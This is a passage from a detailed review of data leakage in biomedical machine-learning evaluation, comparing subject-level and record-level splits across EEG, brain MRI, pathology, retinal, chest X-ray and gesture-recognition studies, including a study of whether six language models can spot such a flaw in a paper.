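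Having less training data cannot explain why the nested networks' accuracy was lower by 11 points or more. With one person per fold, nesting removes only one more person from training, leaving 79 instead of 80 in the Parkinson's data. But the nested scores may be too low for a different reason. The person whose data determines when to stop training has a single diagnosis, so the network may do best on that person when it leans towards that diagnosis in general. It would then do worse on a test subject with a different diagnosis.

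The ten-fold version is less exposed to this problem because data from several people determine when training stops. In this version, nesting lowered ShallowConvNet's scores from 85.4% to 77.1% on Parkinson's disease, from 58.1% to 57.1% on dementia and from 54.7% to 53.4% on movement. These drops are better estimates of the leak for this network, though some of the decline may come from training on about a tenth fewer people.

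Del Pup and colleagues also set aside a further tenth of the people and compared each scheme's estimate with the score on that group. Nested estimates were closer in 10 of 12 combinations of task and network, but usually by only one or two percentage points, and the errors varied widely. The team ran no significance tests because the usual tests assume independence, and the training sets of different folds overlap. The reasoning behind nesting therefore supports it more strongly than this check does.

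Testing on people who were not used in training can still overstate accuracy if researchers can choose among many ways of dividing people into groups. If Del Pup and colleagues had decided when to stop training by using data from whichever other person gave the best result for each test person, DeepConvNet's median accuracy would have been 100% on Parkinson's disease and 99% on dementia.

The leak persists in newer work. The NeurDuo team describes a published protocol for detecting the brain's response to a computer's mistakes, in which the ten test subjects also serve as the validation set. The team instead used part of the training subjects' data for validation. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that some of its earlier results used test scores to choose which network stage to read from, and treats those results as upper bounds.

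### People the networks almost always get wrong

Some people in the disease tasks had nested scores close to zero. The networks misclassified nearly all of their segments, and did so again when a different person's recordings were used to decide when to stop training. Random guessing between patients and healthy people would get about half of the segments right.

Del Pup and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to recognise the training subjects and gave each new person the diagnosis of the training subject they most resembled. Anyone whose EEG resembled another group's would then consistently get the wrong diagnosis. An unusual form of the disease, or a wrong diagnosis in the original data, could have the same effect.

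For other test subjects, changing the one person whose data determined when training stopped could move the score across almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

Longer recordings help less when a network's errors are concentrated in particular people. The dementia dataset has about 196 four-second segments per person. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over that many segments would correct almost all of them. But when a network gets nearly every segment from a person wrong, the vote is wrong too. The precision of the score therefore depends far more on the number of people in the test set than on the number of segments.

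### Leaks between the stages of a pipeline

Even nested validation fails if the test subjects have already influenced the data a model receives. In *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own work on patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

Zhou and colleagues aimed to identify patients who would not wake up. Wrongly predicting this could lead doctors to withdraw life support from someone who would have recovered, so the team measured sensitivity at 99% specificity, which is the share of patients with a poor outcome whom the model identifies when it misjudges only 1% of those who recover.

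The recordings last many hours, too long for a network to process in one go. Zhou and colleagues divided the work into two stages:

1. A convolutional network learns to predict the outcome from five-minute windows. Its internal features give a compact summary of each window.
2. A second network reads a patient's summaries in order and makes one prediction for the patient.

In their early experiments, patients from the first stage's training data also appeared in the second stage. This overlap can make validation misleading even when no patient is in both the second stage's training and validation sets. The first network has already learned the outcomes of patients in both sets, and its summaries of their windows partly encode those outcomes. The second network's task is therefore easier than it will be with new patients.

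To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues trained the first network on 581 patients and used a separate group of 150 for the second stage, 90 for training and 60 for validation. They kept another 500 patients for the final test. They also repeated the leaky arrangement on purpose:

| Sensitivity at 99% specificity | Patients shared between stages | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | above 0.80 | 0.649 |
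| Final test, 500 new patients | 0.324 | 0.618 |

Sharing patients inflated the validation score and also produced a worse model, which found only about half as many of the patients with a poor outcome. The second network had presumably learned to rely on summaries that were much more informative for patients used in training than for new ones. Cavallo and colleagues saw a similar double effect in their study of autistic children, where record-level tuning reduced accuracy on new children.

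It is uncertain exactly how much the leak hurt performance. Roughly a quarter of the patients survived, so the test group probably includes between 100 and 200 survivors. At 99% specificity, only one false alarm is allowed, so the sensitivity depends on the scores of one or two survivors. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.407 to 0.687 for the clean model and none for the leaky one. They also give two different test AUROCs for the leaky model, 0.730 and 0.900, compared with 0.909 for the clean one. If 0.900 is right, the leak barely affected the overall ranking of patients but hurt performance at the strict threshold that matters to doctors.

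### Pretrained networks and the people they have already seen

Large pretrained EEG networks, often called foundation models, have the same two-stage structure on a larger scale. Developers first train a network on thousands of hours of recordings, usually without labels, for example by having it reconstruct hidden parts of the signal. They or other researchers then adapt it to a particular diagnosis with a small labelled dataset. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a subject-level split of the small dataset does not guarantee that the network has never seen the test subjects, because their recordings may have been in the pretraining data.

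This can easily happen because much of the field relies on data from one hospital. The Temple University Hospital EEG Corpus has recordings of about 15,000 people. One labelled subset, TUAB, has recordings of 2,383 people marked as normal or abnormal (*EEG-Bench*, 2025). Researchers often pretrain on the full corpus and test on TUAB. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that TUAB either was in the pretraining data or closely resembled it for all five pretrained networks it examined. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, five of six networks had pretraining data from the same hospital, so the team added test tasks from elsewhere.

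The audit in *NeurDuo-EEG* found two cases in which a competing network's pretraining data included the test dataset. LaBraM had most likely been pretrained on the signals, though not the labels, of all ten test subjects in one task. The released version of another network, BIOT, had been trained with seizure labels on 20 of the 24 CHB-MIT folders. Those 20 folders contain 88.6% of the segments in the NeurDuo team's test, so BIOT's score on the patients in those folders does not measure accuracy on new people.

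Despite its exposure to labelled data, BIOT was not a strong competitor on CHB-MIT. Its area under the precision-recall curve was at most 0.208, the best score among the six older pretrained networks, while a conventional method with no pretraining reached 0.285. The comparison does not show how much worse BIOT would have done without the overlap.

Pretraining on the test subjects' recordings without their labels should do less harm, because the network cannot memorise a diagnosis it never received. It could still learn to represent those recordings better than recordings from new people. *NOMAD-EEG* (2026) describes results on overlapping datasets as measuring performance within a familiar collection, not transfer to a new one. For an unbiased estimate, Yuval and Rosset require test subjects and future patients to have the same relation to the model. That condition fails here, because a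 patient at another hospital will not have been in the pretraining data.

Some evidence suggests that overlap has not distorted the main comparisons. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) ranks pretrained networks over many datasets, then recalculates each network's average rank without the datasets it was pretrained on. The top networks stayed in the same order. However, all of the scores could be too high by similar amounts without changing the order. To measure the inflation directly, a team would have to pretrain the same network twice, with and without the test subjects, much as Yeh and colleagues did with speakers in their depression experiment.

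Some teams remove the test data before pretraining. REVE was pretrained without the TUAB recordings, among others, and *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* excluded every recording that belonged to one of its test datasets. Test patients may still remain in the pretraining data, because a patient who visited the hospital several times may have one recording in TUAB and others elsewhere in the full corpus. Only a check of patient identifiers would find them.

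Checking dataset names can also miss overlap, because, as *NS-Copilot* (2026) notes, the same group of people can appear in public archives under several identifiers. The dementia dataset that Del Pup and colleagues used, for example, has an alternative release with a different number. *NS-Copilot* looked for both versions in the pretraining data of nine networks and found neither. *Brain4FMs* (2026) leaves results with known or suspected overlap out of its main comparison and reports them in an appendix.

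Pretraining also makes random segment-level splits riskier. *DEFT* (2026) reports that a simple classifier identifies people more easily from the features of pretrained networks than from the raw EEG, but predicts the label only modestly better. Adapting a network to a diagnosis can strengthen this tendency. In all 12 combinations of network and dataset that Lin and colleagues tested, adaptation increased the share of feature variation due to differences between people by 10 to 63 percentage points.

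Differences between people can lower accuracy on new people even when nobody appears in both the training and test data. Lin and colleagues removed the directions in the feature space that separated one person from another, then used the remaining features to tell mental arithmetic from rest. Balanced accuracy on new people rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. This method can't be used for a diagnosis such as dementia, because each person has only one label, and removing everything that distinguishes people also removes whatever distinguishes patients from healthy people.

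## Medical images with several pictures per patient

Imaging datasets, like EEG datasets, often hold many records from each patient. An MRI scan of the brain is a stack of cross-sections, called slices, and developers often give a network each slice as a separate example. Pathology slides are usually too large to process whole, so developers cut them into small squares called tiles. A retinal scan contains many neighbouring cross-sections, and eye clinics usually photograph both eyes. Some hospital patients have dozens of chest X-rays.

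Randomly splitting each patient's pictures between training and test sets inflates estimates of accuracy on new patients, by amounts ranging from about one percentage point for pictures of both eyes to more than 50 for image slices of the brain.

### Slices of one brain scan

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 studies that used convolutional networks to detect Alzheimer's disease or its early stages on MRI scans. They found clear leakage from the test data in six studies, five of which had not split their data by subject. Another ten gave too little detail to rule leakage out.

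Studies with no sign of leakage typically reported 76 to 91% accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, while several with possible leakage reported 96 to 100%. The most cited of the 32 studies reported 99%, but two other teams got 82% when they ran its code.

Wen and colleagues then produced the leak on purpose. They took 129 slices from each of roughly 470 people and trained a network on single slices, using five-fold cross-validation. Balanced accuracy was 0.79 when they split the data by subject and 1.00 in every fold when they split the slices at random. Under the random split, each test slice had about 102 other slices of the same brain in the training set.

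They had also set aside 100 patients and 100 healthy people at the start. On these new people, the network from the random split scored 0.75 and the one from the subject-level split scored 0.76, so the random split had done little harm to the network even though it had badly distorted the accuracy estimate. On two outside datasets, the network from the random split did slightly better (0.80 against 0.76, and 0.68 against 0.65), perhaps because a random split lets a network train on slices from everyone instead of four-fifths of the people. Cavallo and colleagues, however, had seen accuracy on new children fall after record-level tuning, so the harm to the model seems to depend on what developers use the leaky score to decide.

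The leak can also occur without slicing. Wen and colleagues cite a 2018 study of whole brain scans in which some people had been scanned on several dates, and splitting by scan instead of by person raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Splitting by person too late can also cause a leak. If developers first make altered copies of each image to enlarge the dataset, copies of one image can end up in both the training and test sets.

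Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the inflation for Alzheimer's disease and newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease. They kept only the eight most informative slices per person, by a standard measure, and used nested cross-validation with both kinds of split. The table gives results for two versions of VGG16, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They retrained every layer in one version, and in the other they froze the pretrained layers and trained only the last three.

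| Dataset | People | Subject-level accuracy, all layers trained | Slice-level accuracy, all layers trained | Inflation, all layers trained | Inflation, mostly frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 66.1% | 97.0% | 30.9 points | 28.2 points |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 66.5% | 95.2% | 28.8 points | 25.2 points |
| Alzheimer's, subsets of OASIS | 34 | 54.3% | 99.3% | 45.0 points | 44.8 points |
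| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 46.9% | 94.4% | 47.4 points | 45.8 points |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 43.0% | 97.8% | 54.8 points | 42.1 points |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49.3% | 94.8% | 45.6 points | 42.6 points |

The inflation of 29 to 55% given in the paper's abstract is in percentage points and roughly matches the results for the version with all layers trained.

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person in the OASIS dataset a random diagnosis. The network still labelled about 95% of slices correctly under the random split, so a few slices were enough to match people to their labels in a group of 200. Chaibub Neto and colleagues had already got a similar result by shuffling diagnoses in the voice data.

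The slice-level scores are between 94 and 99% for every disease, so the size of the inflation depends mostly on how well the network does on new people. It did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease, which left the most room for inflation.

Yagis and colleagues emphasise the danger in small datasets, and their OASIS results support this. Cutting the dataset from 200 people to 34 increased the inflation by 14 points, about 12 from lower accuracy on new people and 2 from higher accuracy on known ones. But the disease mattered at least as much as the number of people, since inflation was larger with 200 people in the Parkinson's dataset than with 34 in the Alzheimer's one.

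These networks overfitted badly, as Yagis and colleagues acknowledge, and several reached 100% on their training data. A better-tuned network would probably be more accurate on new people and so show less inflation. Wen and colleagues got 0.79 from single slices, though with more than twice as many people.

The experiments also explain why an earlier team reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people from OASIS. The team's code showed that it had split the data by slice. Yagis and colleagues got about 97% when they did the same with a similar network, and 66% when they split by subject.

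Slice-level splits do not explain every surprisingly high score. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to replicate a study that had reported accuracies up to 99.99%. Splitting by slice instead of by subject brought the replication much closer to the published scores, but its median accuracy was still only 84%.

Many papers don't say how they split their images, so it is hard to know how often images from one patient end up in both the training and test sets. According to *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a review, about 31% of studies used slices or patches of images, and few of those that trained convolutional networks on them reported a subject-level split.

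### Forty people and three splits

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity by scanning the brain repeatedly over several minutes. Each scan consists of slices, so one session yields many pictures of every part of the brain, some taken only moments apart.

Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, used fMRI to look for Parkinson's disease in its prodromal stage, before the typical movement problems appear. The dataset had 20 people thought to be at this stage, most of them with a sleep disorder that can be an early sign, and 20 healthy people. Rahman turned their scans into several thousand slices and split them in three ways:

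- At random, with 70% of the slices for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
- By person, with 32 people for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing, in a single random draw.
- By person again, with many random draws, keeping the one with the highest test score.

| Split | MobileNet (small network) | Inception-ResNet (large network) |
|---|---|---|
| Random slices | about 99% | 99.9% |
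| People, one draw | 67.2% | 63.0% |
| People, best draw | 81.2% | 75.3% |

Every network scored about 99% or higher under the random split, so the scores were not useful for telling which was better. In the single split by person, accuracy ranged from 58% to 67%.

MobileNet's accuracy ranged from the high 50s to just over 80% depending on who was in the test set, with an average in the mid-60s. Each test person supplies about a quarter of the test slices, so one unusual person can shift the result a lot. Even within the single draw, MobileNet scored 83.7% on the four validation people and 67.2% on the four test people. Part of that difference may come from early stopping, which used the validation people.

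Rahman calls the best draw an optimistic upper bound, yet the abstract presents 60 to 81% as a realistic range for new people. The 81% is inflated because Rahman chose that draw for its test score, which is a different reason from the one behind the inflated 99%. The average, in the mid-60s, is a better summary, although it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Rahman also concludes that small networks generalise better than large ones when data are scarce. MobileNet came first in both person-level splits, but four test people are too few to establish a ranking.

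### Tiles, retinal scans and blood cells

In pathology, tiles from one tissue sample share the patient's tissue, the stain and the scanner. *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola et al., 2019) found that performance estimates were inflated unless all tiles from a person or a tissue specimen stayed on the same side of the split. It cites six studies that split their data by patient and six that did not report whether they had.

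Later papers disagree about the units of their largest effect. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) gives it as 41 percentage points, while *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives 41%. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 70.5% would be an increase of 41% but only 20.5 points. Both describe 41 as the maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical inflation.

Splitting by slide can still put the same patient in both the training and test sets if some patients have several slides. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* distinguishes leaks between tiles of one slide, between slides of one patient and between patients of one hospital. It also warns about newer models that answer questions about slides in words. Each leaked case can bring a whole written record into training, so a model may base its answer on the patient's memorized report instead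 of the slide.

A separate external test prevents leakage in the development data from inflating the final score. The organisers of PANDA, a competition to grade prostate cancer, tested entries on hidden data from the United States and Europe. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* questions whether competitors had kept each patient's images together when splitting the development data. If they had not, they may have chosen the wrong models, but the overlap could not raise their scores on new patients.

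Optical coherence tomography uses light to image cross-sections of the retina and other tissue, and neighbouring cross-sections look much alike. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu and colleagues (2022) examined the effect of data splitting using three commonly used public datasets of these images.

Pictures of separate cells have less in common than neighbouring slices. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, studied 10,661 pictures of single blood cells from 73 people, about 146 per person. A pretrained network with frozen weights turned each picture into 1,280 numbers, and Albzour trained classifiers on those numbers alone to tell leukaemia cells from normal ones. With LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, the AUROC was 0.920 under a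 random split and 0.880 under a subject-level split. The inflation was also about 0.04 with a support vector machine.

Albzour expects more inflation in a network trained end to end, where all layers adapt to the task, because it could also memorise each person's staining and cell texture. If so, 0.04 would be a lower bound, but the study did not test this.

The subject-level estimate was also too high. On 1,867 pictures from 28 new people, LightGBM's AUROC was 0.744, 0.136 below the estimate from subject-level cross-validation. That gap is more than three times the inflation from random splitting. The new pictures came from a separate part of the original challenge, so they may have differed systematically. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because a score from 28 people is imprecise. The best network scored 0.882 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.767 to 0.934 from resampling whole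 patients.

### Two eyes of one person

A model has far less chance to recognise patients when the dataset has only two photographs of each, one per eye. For any test photograph, the training set contains at most one photograph of the same patient, and it shows the other eye.

*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in ODIR-5K, a public collection of retinal photographs. The task is to determine whether an eye is normal or has disease in any of seven categories, including glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. Several published studies had split this dataset by photograph.

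Simply comparing a random split with a subject-level split would give the two models different test sets, and one might be easier than the other. Ullah and colleagues avoided this with a matched design:

1. They set aside 500 test patients and trained one model on both eyes of 2,332 other patients.
2. They divided the test patients into 362 "exposed" and 138 "unseen" patients.
3. They trained another model after replacing 362 of the training photographs with the left eyes of the exposed patients. The training set stayed the same size.
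4. They tested both models on the right eyes of the exposed patients and on both eyes of the unseen patients.

They chose 362 because, in a random split with 70% of the photographs in training, the photograph of a test patient's other eye is in the training set about 70% of the time. They repeated the experiment with three different divisions of the test patients.

| Average AUROC | 362 exposed eyes | 276 eyes of unseen patients |
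|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the exposed patients' other eyes | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Model trained on none of the test patients | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Difference | +0.012 | −0.004 |

Training on a patient's other eye seems to have raised the AUROC by about 1.2 percentage points. The unseen patients act as a control, because a model that was better overall should also have done better on them, and this one did not. Subtracting the difference for unseen patients gives an effect of 1.6 points, though it varied from 0.7 to 2.9 across the three repetitions.

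The evidence for the effect is weak. Ullah and colleagues ran a significance test on one repetition, and the difference for exposed eyes was not significant (p = 0.17). All three repetitions used the same 500 test patients, so they are not independent confirmations. The two models also trained for different numbers of passes through the data (12 and 15), and comparing exposed with unseen patients may not fully correct for that.

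Many retinal diseases affect only one eye, which probably helps keep the effect of the split small. In 53% of the cases where a patient had one of the diseases, it affected only one eye, so copying the other eye's label would often give the wrong answer. Some published studies give both eyes the patient's overall diagnosis, which marks many healthy eyes as diseased. Ullah and colleagues found that training on such labels lowered AUROC from 0.911 to 0.884. This was a bigger change than the split caused, although it was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

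Studies that split ODIR-5K by photograph have reported AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.96, compared with the 0.91 to 0.92 that Ullah and colleagues achieved on new patients. Training on a test patient's other eye could explain only a small part of this gap. The studies also used different labels and scoring rules.

### Chest X-rays with health records

The clinical measurements that accompany an image can identify a patient even when the image does not. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark, described in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*. The benchmark used 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients to predict eight diagnoses, such as pneumonia and fractures. Each X-ray came with 11 variables from the patient's health record, including age, heart rate, blood counts and smoking status.

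In the dataset, every X-ray of a patient had the same 11 values, even if the X-rays were years apart. These values formed 9,821 distinct combinations, and only 152 of them belonged to more than one patient. About 92% of patients had a combination that nobody else had, so the combination identified them.

All of a patient's X-rays also had the same eight labels. Bui and colleagues found that these labels came from the diagnosis codes for a single hospital admission and had been copied to the patient's other X-rays. Only 36% of X-rays had labels from their own admission.

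To see how far identity alone could go, Bui and colleagues built a lookup table that learned nothing about disease. For each test X-ray, it searched the training data for the same 11 values and copied the labels. They scored it by F2, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. F2 needs a baseline, because calling every patient positive gives perfect recall. If a share p of cases is positive, this gives

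F2 = 5p / (4p + 1)

For pneumonia, with 27.4% of X-rays positive, it comes to 0.65. Averaged over the eight diagnoses it is 0.282.

Under a record-level split, the lookup table had an F2 of 0.788, and the best models trained on the health records had 0.791. Under a subject-level split, the models' F2 fell to 0.280, no better than calling everyone positive. The score for scoliosis, the rarest diagnosis, with 45 positive patients, fell from 0.860 to zero when each patient counted once.

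The record-level test set included some patients who were absent from training, and the models did equally badly on them. The models' F2 score was 0.942 for known patients and 0.227 for new ones. Choosing a better decision threshold for the new patients raised their score only to 0.336, and labeling everyone positive would give 0.335.

Bui and colleagues then kept the same X-rays and health-record variables but replaced the copied labels, first with the codes from each X-ray's own admission and then with findings from the radiologist's report on that X-ray.

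| Source of labels | Models, record-level F2 | Models, subject-level F2 | Lookup table, record-level F2 | Everyone positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One admission, copied to all X-rays | 0.791 | 0.280 | 0.788 | 0.282 |
| The X-ray's own admission | 0.421 | 0.294 | 0.355 | 0.291 |
| The X-ray's own report | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.297 | 0.370 |

The health-record values identified the patients equally well in all three cases, but inflation fell from 0.51 to 0.13 and then to 0.02. This is unusually direct evidence that between-subject labels make the leak worse, although the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the reports cover a somewhat different set of conditions and some conditions are more common than others.

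Models that used only the images showed almost no inflation, even with the copied labels (0.283 against 0.277). The re-identification study described earlier found that chest X-rays can identify patients very accurately. But these models received only 11 scores from a pretrained network, one for each possible abnormality, which probably left out most of the identifying detail.

The split also changed which method looked best. With health records and a record-level split, ensembles of deep decision trees scored up to 0.793 and logistic regression scored 0.313. With a patient-level split, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the ensembles. Unlike logistic regression, deep trees can store exact combinations of values. When Bui and colleagues limited the trees to three levels, a random forest's record-level score dropped from 0.788 to 0.366. A developer relying on leaky validation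 data would not have limited the depth, because those data favoured unlimited depth in 75 of 80 cases.

In the original benchmark, health records had seemed far more informative than images. When no patient was in both the training and test sets and labels came from the right admission, the 11 variables were useless and the patient's earlier diagnoses were the best input, with an F2 of 0.439. Features from RAD-DINO, a large pretrained image network, also beat the 11 variables, but RAD-DINO had been pretrained on 96.6% of these X-rays, without labels.

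### Why the inflation varies so much

Raw inflation is hard to compare between studies, because a model that already scores well on new people can't score much higher. Dividing the inflation by the gap between the subject-level score and a perfect score gives the fraction of the possible increase that the leak produces. These fractions are only a rough guide, because the measures in the table differ.

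| Data | Measure | Record-level | Subject-level | Share of room filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's MRI slices, Wen and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Prodromal Parkinson's fMRI slices, MobileNet | Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.67 | 97% |
| Alzheimer's MRI slices, Yagis and colleagues (OASIS, 200 people) | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.66 | 91% |
| Health records, copied labels | F2 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 71% |
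| Leukaemia cells, LightGBM | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.88 | 33% |
| Fellow eyes, exposed patients | AUROC | 0.925 | 0.913 | 14% |
| Health records, labels from each report | F2 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 3% |

How similar a patient's records are to each other explains much of the order. Neighbouring brain slices are almost identical, and the copied health records are exactly identical. The leak in these cases is about as severe as the one *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* found for Alzheimer's disease. Two cells from one patient share a stain and a microscope but differ in shape, and a patient's left and right eyes also differ.

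Adding more patients does little to prevent inflated accuracy if the signature is strong enough. Wen and colleagues still got a perfect score with several hundred people, and the lookup table worked with more than 10,000. Larger studies reduce inflation more reliably by improving accuracy on new people, as in the comparison of 34 and 200 people from OASIS.

Training a network end to end seems to contribute less to the inflation than Albzour suggests, at least for brain slices. Freezing most of VGG16 reduced the inflation by less than 4 points in five of the six datasets that Yagis and colleagues tested, and by 13 points in the smallest Parkinson's dataset. The three layers they still trained were apparently enough to memorise people from the frozen features. In the chest X-ray study, deep trees also memorised patients from 11 fixed numbers. These results suggest that frozen features do not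 fully explain the small inflation in the leukaemia study. Settling the question would require training a full network on the same cells under both splits.

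## Gestures and other tasks where each person supplies every class

If everyone in the dataset performs every gesture, recognising a person does not reveal which gesture they are making. A random split can still inflate a model's score, because the model can learn how each person makes each gesture. The model can also match a test segment to training segments from a moment earlier or later in the same recording.

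### Ten gestures from six people

Liu and Szirányi (2021), in *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning*, describe a system for signalling to a rescue drone. Waving both arms calls for help, and waving one arm cancels the call. The program OpenPose locates in the camera image 18 points on the body, such as the elbows and knees, and a small neural network uses them to choose among ten gestures.

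Six members of the laboratory, aged between 20 and 30, supplied 9,869 samples, an average of 164 per person for each gesture. Liu and Szirányi used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. They report that the network correctly classified 99.47% of the training samples and 99.09% of the test samples, or about nine errors among 987 test samples. The same six people took part in the live trial.

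Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation"*, argues that Liu and Szirányi's test score is a poor guide to accuracy on new people because they split individual video frames at random. The original paper gives the split percentages but not how the team chose the test samples. In the abstract, Varga presents the random split as established, but in the body he calls it the most plausible interpretation.

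The 90/10 ratio is the best evidence that the split was not made by person. If six people contribute equally, holding out one of them removes about 17% of the data, not 10%. This is not conclusive, because Liu and Szirányi do not give the number of samples per person, and one person may have supplied only a tenth. But they would probably have said so if they had held out a person.

Varga also points to the training and test curves, which rose almost together to above 99%, with the test curve often slightly ahead. This is weaker evidence, because matching curves mean that the test samples were no harder than the training samples, which would also happen if the ten gestures were easy to tell apart no matter who made them. The test curve can also run ahead, at least early in training, because of how Keras, the software that Liu and Szirányi used, calculates accuracy. It averages training accuracy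 over a whole pass through the data, while the network is still improving, but measures test accuracy at the end of the pass.

The third sign is that the network almost never confused one gesture with another. Varga takes this to mean that it had learned cues specific to the performers instead of the gestures, but it must also have recognised the gestures, at least as these six people make them. If all six made the gestures in the same proportions, a model that could identify only the person in the picture could do no better than always choosing "Cancel", the most common gesture, which would be right 20% of the time.

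A random split would have made that far easier. For each test sample, the training set would have contained about 147 samples of the same person making the same gesture. If the samples were consecutive video frames, the training set would have contained at least one of the two adjacent frames 99% of the time.

The leak is therefore likely, but it is inferred, and its effect is unknown because Varga did not retrain the network with people held out. Retraining it that way would take only six runs. Liu and Szirányi do not appear to have published a reply.

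Liu and Szirányi disclose in the original paper that they kept the version of the network that scored highest on the test data, a flaw because they used the same data to choose the model and to evaluate it. This probably inflated the reported accuracy only slightly, since there were nearly 1,000 test samples and scores had levelled off.

### Six language models read the paper

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, April 2026) used the same paper to test whether AI systems can find such flaws. Varga gave the full PDF to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. He told each model to act as a data scientist and determine whether the procedure was "free from data leakage", looking in particular at the evaluation protocol, the confusion matrix (a table of which gestures the network mistook for which) and the learning curves.

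All six flagged the probable overlap of people between the training and test sets as a serious problem. In the February critique, Varga had shown three models only the learning curves, and all three flagged a possible leak. One of them, GPT-5.1, cautioned that the plots alone could not prove it.

Varga describes the April test as blind because the models did not see the critique, but the prompt named the type of flaw and listed the places to look for it. There was no comparison paper with a sound split, so a model that finds leakage in every paper would have done just as well. The six similar answers about one paper only weakly confirm each other, because the models have probably learned from much of the same literature. Varga acknowledges that a single case cannot show how well the approach generalises.

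The answers also contained mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that Liu and Szirányi report using a random split, but they do not report this. Kimi 2.5 and GLM-5 gave wrong totals for the number of samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the accuracy curve as reaching about 97% in the first pass through the data, while Gemini read the same curve as starting near 50%. However, only GLM-5 noticed that the team had used test accuracy to choose the final network.

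The experiment supports only the conclusion that these models could recognise a well-known flaw in a short paper when asked about that kind of flaw. A journal that wanted to screen submissions this way would also need to know how often the models raise false alarms. Measuring that would take many papers, including some that had split their data by subject.

### When neighbouring segments leak

The idea that adjacent segments can inflate a score predates the 2017 dispute over smartphone data. Researchers in activity recognition usually assumed that accuracy on known users was a system's upper limit. In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz (2015) showed that this assumption fails when the accuracy comes from random cross-validation, because adjacent segments of a recording are not independent. They proposed "meta-segmented" cross-validation, which keeps runs of neighbouring segments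 together. Accuracy fell significantly on two datasets, particularly for long, repetitive activities like walking, where one second looks much like the next and has the same label.

Many later studies used random splits anyway. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that cut recordings into windows and split the windows at random. In one, sensors in a carpet recorded eight people's steps, and the researchers started a new three-second window every 0.02 seconds. Consecutive windows therefore shared more than 99% of their measurements, and almost every moment appeared in 150 windows.

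Some of the 18 studies also tested their models on new people and found lower accuracy. According to Tello and colleagues, the researchers attributed the drop entirely to differences in how people perform the activities. Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, also start from the correlation between samples from the same person. But holding out a person also removes that person's neighbouring segments from the training data, so the drop combines the effect of differences between people with the effect of losing similar neighbouring segments. A study that detected eating from the movement of a muscle at the temple reported 94.4% accuracy with random folds and 89% on new people. Its windows did not overlap, but how much of the 5.4-point difference came from similar neighbouring windows cannot be determined from the two scores.

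### Shuffled and contiguous splits within a person

Researchers can isolate the effect of neighbouring records by comparing two splits of the same person's data, one shuffled and one divided into contiguous blocks. *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) makes this comparison for functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen in the outer brain. The benchmark has 375 participants and 23 tasks, such as tapping a finger on the left or right hand, or alternating mental arithmetic with rest. A typical trial lasted about 15 seconds.

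For the contiguous split, they divided each person's trials into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block in turn. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 23 tasks and ten models. The figure for new people is calculated from the averages they report for each model.

| Test | Test person's data in training | Neighbouring trials in training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, shuffled trials | Yes | Yes | 59.9% |
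| Same person, contiguous blocks | Yes | Only at the edges of blocks | 58.6% |
| New people | No | No | 55.4% |

Switching to contiguous blocks lowered mean accuracy by only 1.3 points. Guessing would give about 42% on average, so the drop was roughly 7% of the models' accuracy above chance. Excluding four tasks reduced the drop to 0.3 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed.

The further drop of 3.2 points for new people probably understates how much a model gains from training on the person it is tested on. Each model in the first two rows trained on one person's trials, while those in the third row trained on trials from many people. The larger training set probably offset some of the loss in accuracy from testing on new people.

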